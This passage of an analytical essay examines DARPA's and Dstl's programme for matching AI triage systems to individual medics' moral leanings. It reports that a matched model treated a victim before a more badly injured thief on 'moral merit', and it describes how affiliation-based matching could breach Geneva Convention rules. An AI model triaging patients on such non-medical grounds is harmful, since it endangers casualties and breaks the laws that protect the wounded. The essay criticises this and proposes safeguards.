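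The programme defines a difficult decision as one with no right answer. Its implicit argument is that nobody can mark the system's answers to such decisions, so matching a trusted person may be the best standard available. This is a good argument for some choices. Two excellent medics could disagree about whether to search a collapsed building for more casualties or stay with the three they have found, and a medic who delegates that choice could reasonably want the system to share her approach.

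Matching doesn't work well for all of the programme's own examples. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the more serious injuries. Ravichandran and colleagues report that an unmatched model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When they set the model to a high level of moral desert, it treated the other person first because he had more "moral merit". Matching made the decision worse by the ordinary standards of triage, but by the programme's measure, a medic who shares this leaning should trust the system more.

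Casualties, who may live or die by the system's decisions, also have no say in how it is matched to a medic. A medic's bias affects only the patients that medic sees, but if the medic's profile were copied, the bias could affect many more. The choice of medic would matter a great deal if, as Dstl hopes, the principles of one experienced medic could guide others and larger groups of casualties could get faster treatment.

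DARPA's original comparison with radiologists offered some protection against unusual leanings, since a program had to stay within the range of trusted experts' answers. The later studies matched systems to whoever took part, including people who may have had such leanings. Evaluators could restore the protection by accepting a medic's profile only if it lies within the experts' range.

They could also test competence separately. Kitware (2025) describes an evaluation of its system on more than 10,000 simulated casualties, each labelled according to three standard triage protocols. A protocol can't settle every hard case, but it provides a standard other than the medic's approval. A trial could then include matched systems that sometimes break the protocol, and record whether medics notice or whether shared leanings make them less critical.

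### When a medic's leaning breaks the rules

Some leanings conflict with rules that medics may not set aside. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The article also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, race, religion, political opinions and similar criteria. Article 10 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, which binds Britain but not the United States, also covers wounded civilians and prohibits any distinction on non-medical grounds.

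Affiliation focus is hard to reconcile with these rules. Suppose Lee, the medic with an affiliation score of 0.9, must choose which of two patients to treat first, an enemy soldier who is bleeding heavily or a member of his own unit with a broken wrist. The system rates treating the enemy first at 0.1 for affiliation and treating the comrade first at 0.9. Treating the comrade first matches Lee's score, so a system that uses only this attribute chooses that option. The severity of the wounds doesn't affect the distance between the scores because it isn't one of the attributes.

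Merit focus raises the same problem when a medic has to treat both an attacker and the victim. A preference for patients who can soon return to duty, which Cohn and colleagues give as an example of concern for quality of life, would raise it too. Other attributes are less troubling because the rules don't determine how much danger a medic should accept or whether to keep searching for casualties. The rules also leave room for medical judgement about whether to treat several people with good chances of survival before one who will probably die.

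DARPA doesn't seem to have published a reply to this objection. It promises legal, moral and ethical expertise in its announcements, but the Geneva rule isn't mentioned there, in McVay's slides or in Dstl's account of the British trials. Dstl does specify that its question about affiliation concerns patients with comparable injuries, so no urgent medical reason favours either patient, and the medic has to start with one. This reduces the conflict, but a medic who always breaks ties in favour of his own side is still making a distinction that isn't medical.

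A defender of the programme could add that measuring a bias is different from endorsing it. Medics vary in how much they favour their comrades, so affiliation is a useful attribute for testing whether matching affects trust, and Dstl describes In the Moment as fundamental research. The measurements could also help correct the bias, for example by warning a medic whose answers show a strong preference for his own unit. This defence covers the experiments but would not cover a working system that used the same profiles, and Kitware says the programme's second phase aims to delegate decisions without a human overseeing each one.

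Developers could avoid most of the conflict by applying the rules before the profile, as the driving agent and INCA did. A triage system could rank casualties by urgency, then use the medic's attributes for questions the rules leave open, such as how long to keep searching. The system would ignore affiliation and merit even when breaking ties, which it could do by choosing the nearest patient or drawing lots.

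Such a system would match some medics less closely, and if the findings on trust are right, those medics would be a little less willing to use it. Nobody in the programme has yet reported how much less willing they would be. Researchers could measure this by offering medics a choice between a fully matched system and one that follows the Geneva rule, and telling them which is which. The question will matter more if the method spreads. The second phase has already extended it to cybersecurity, *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) applies it to choosing insurance, and Cohn and colleagues suggest using it for rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force.
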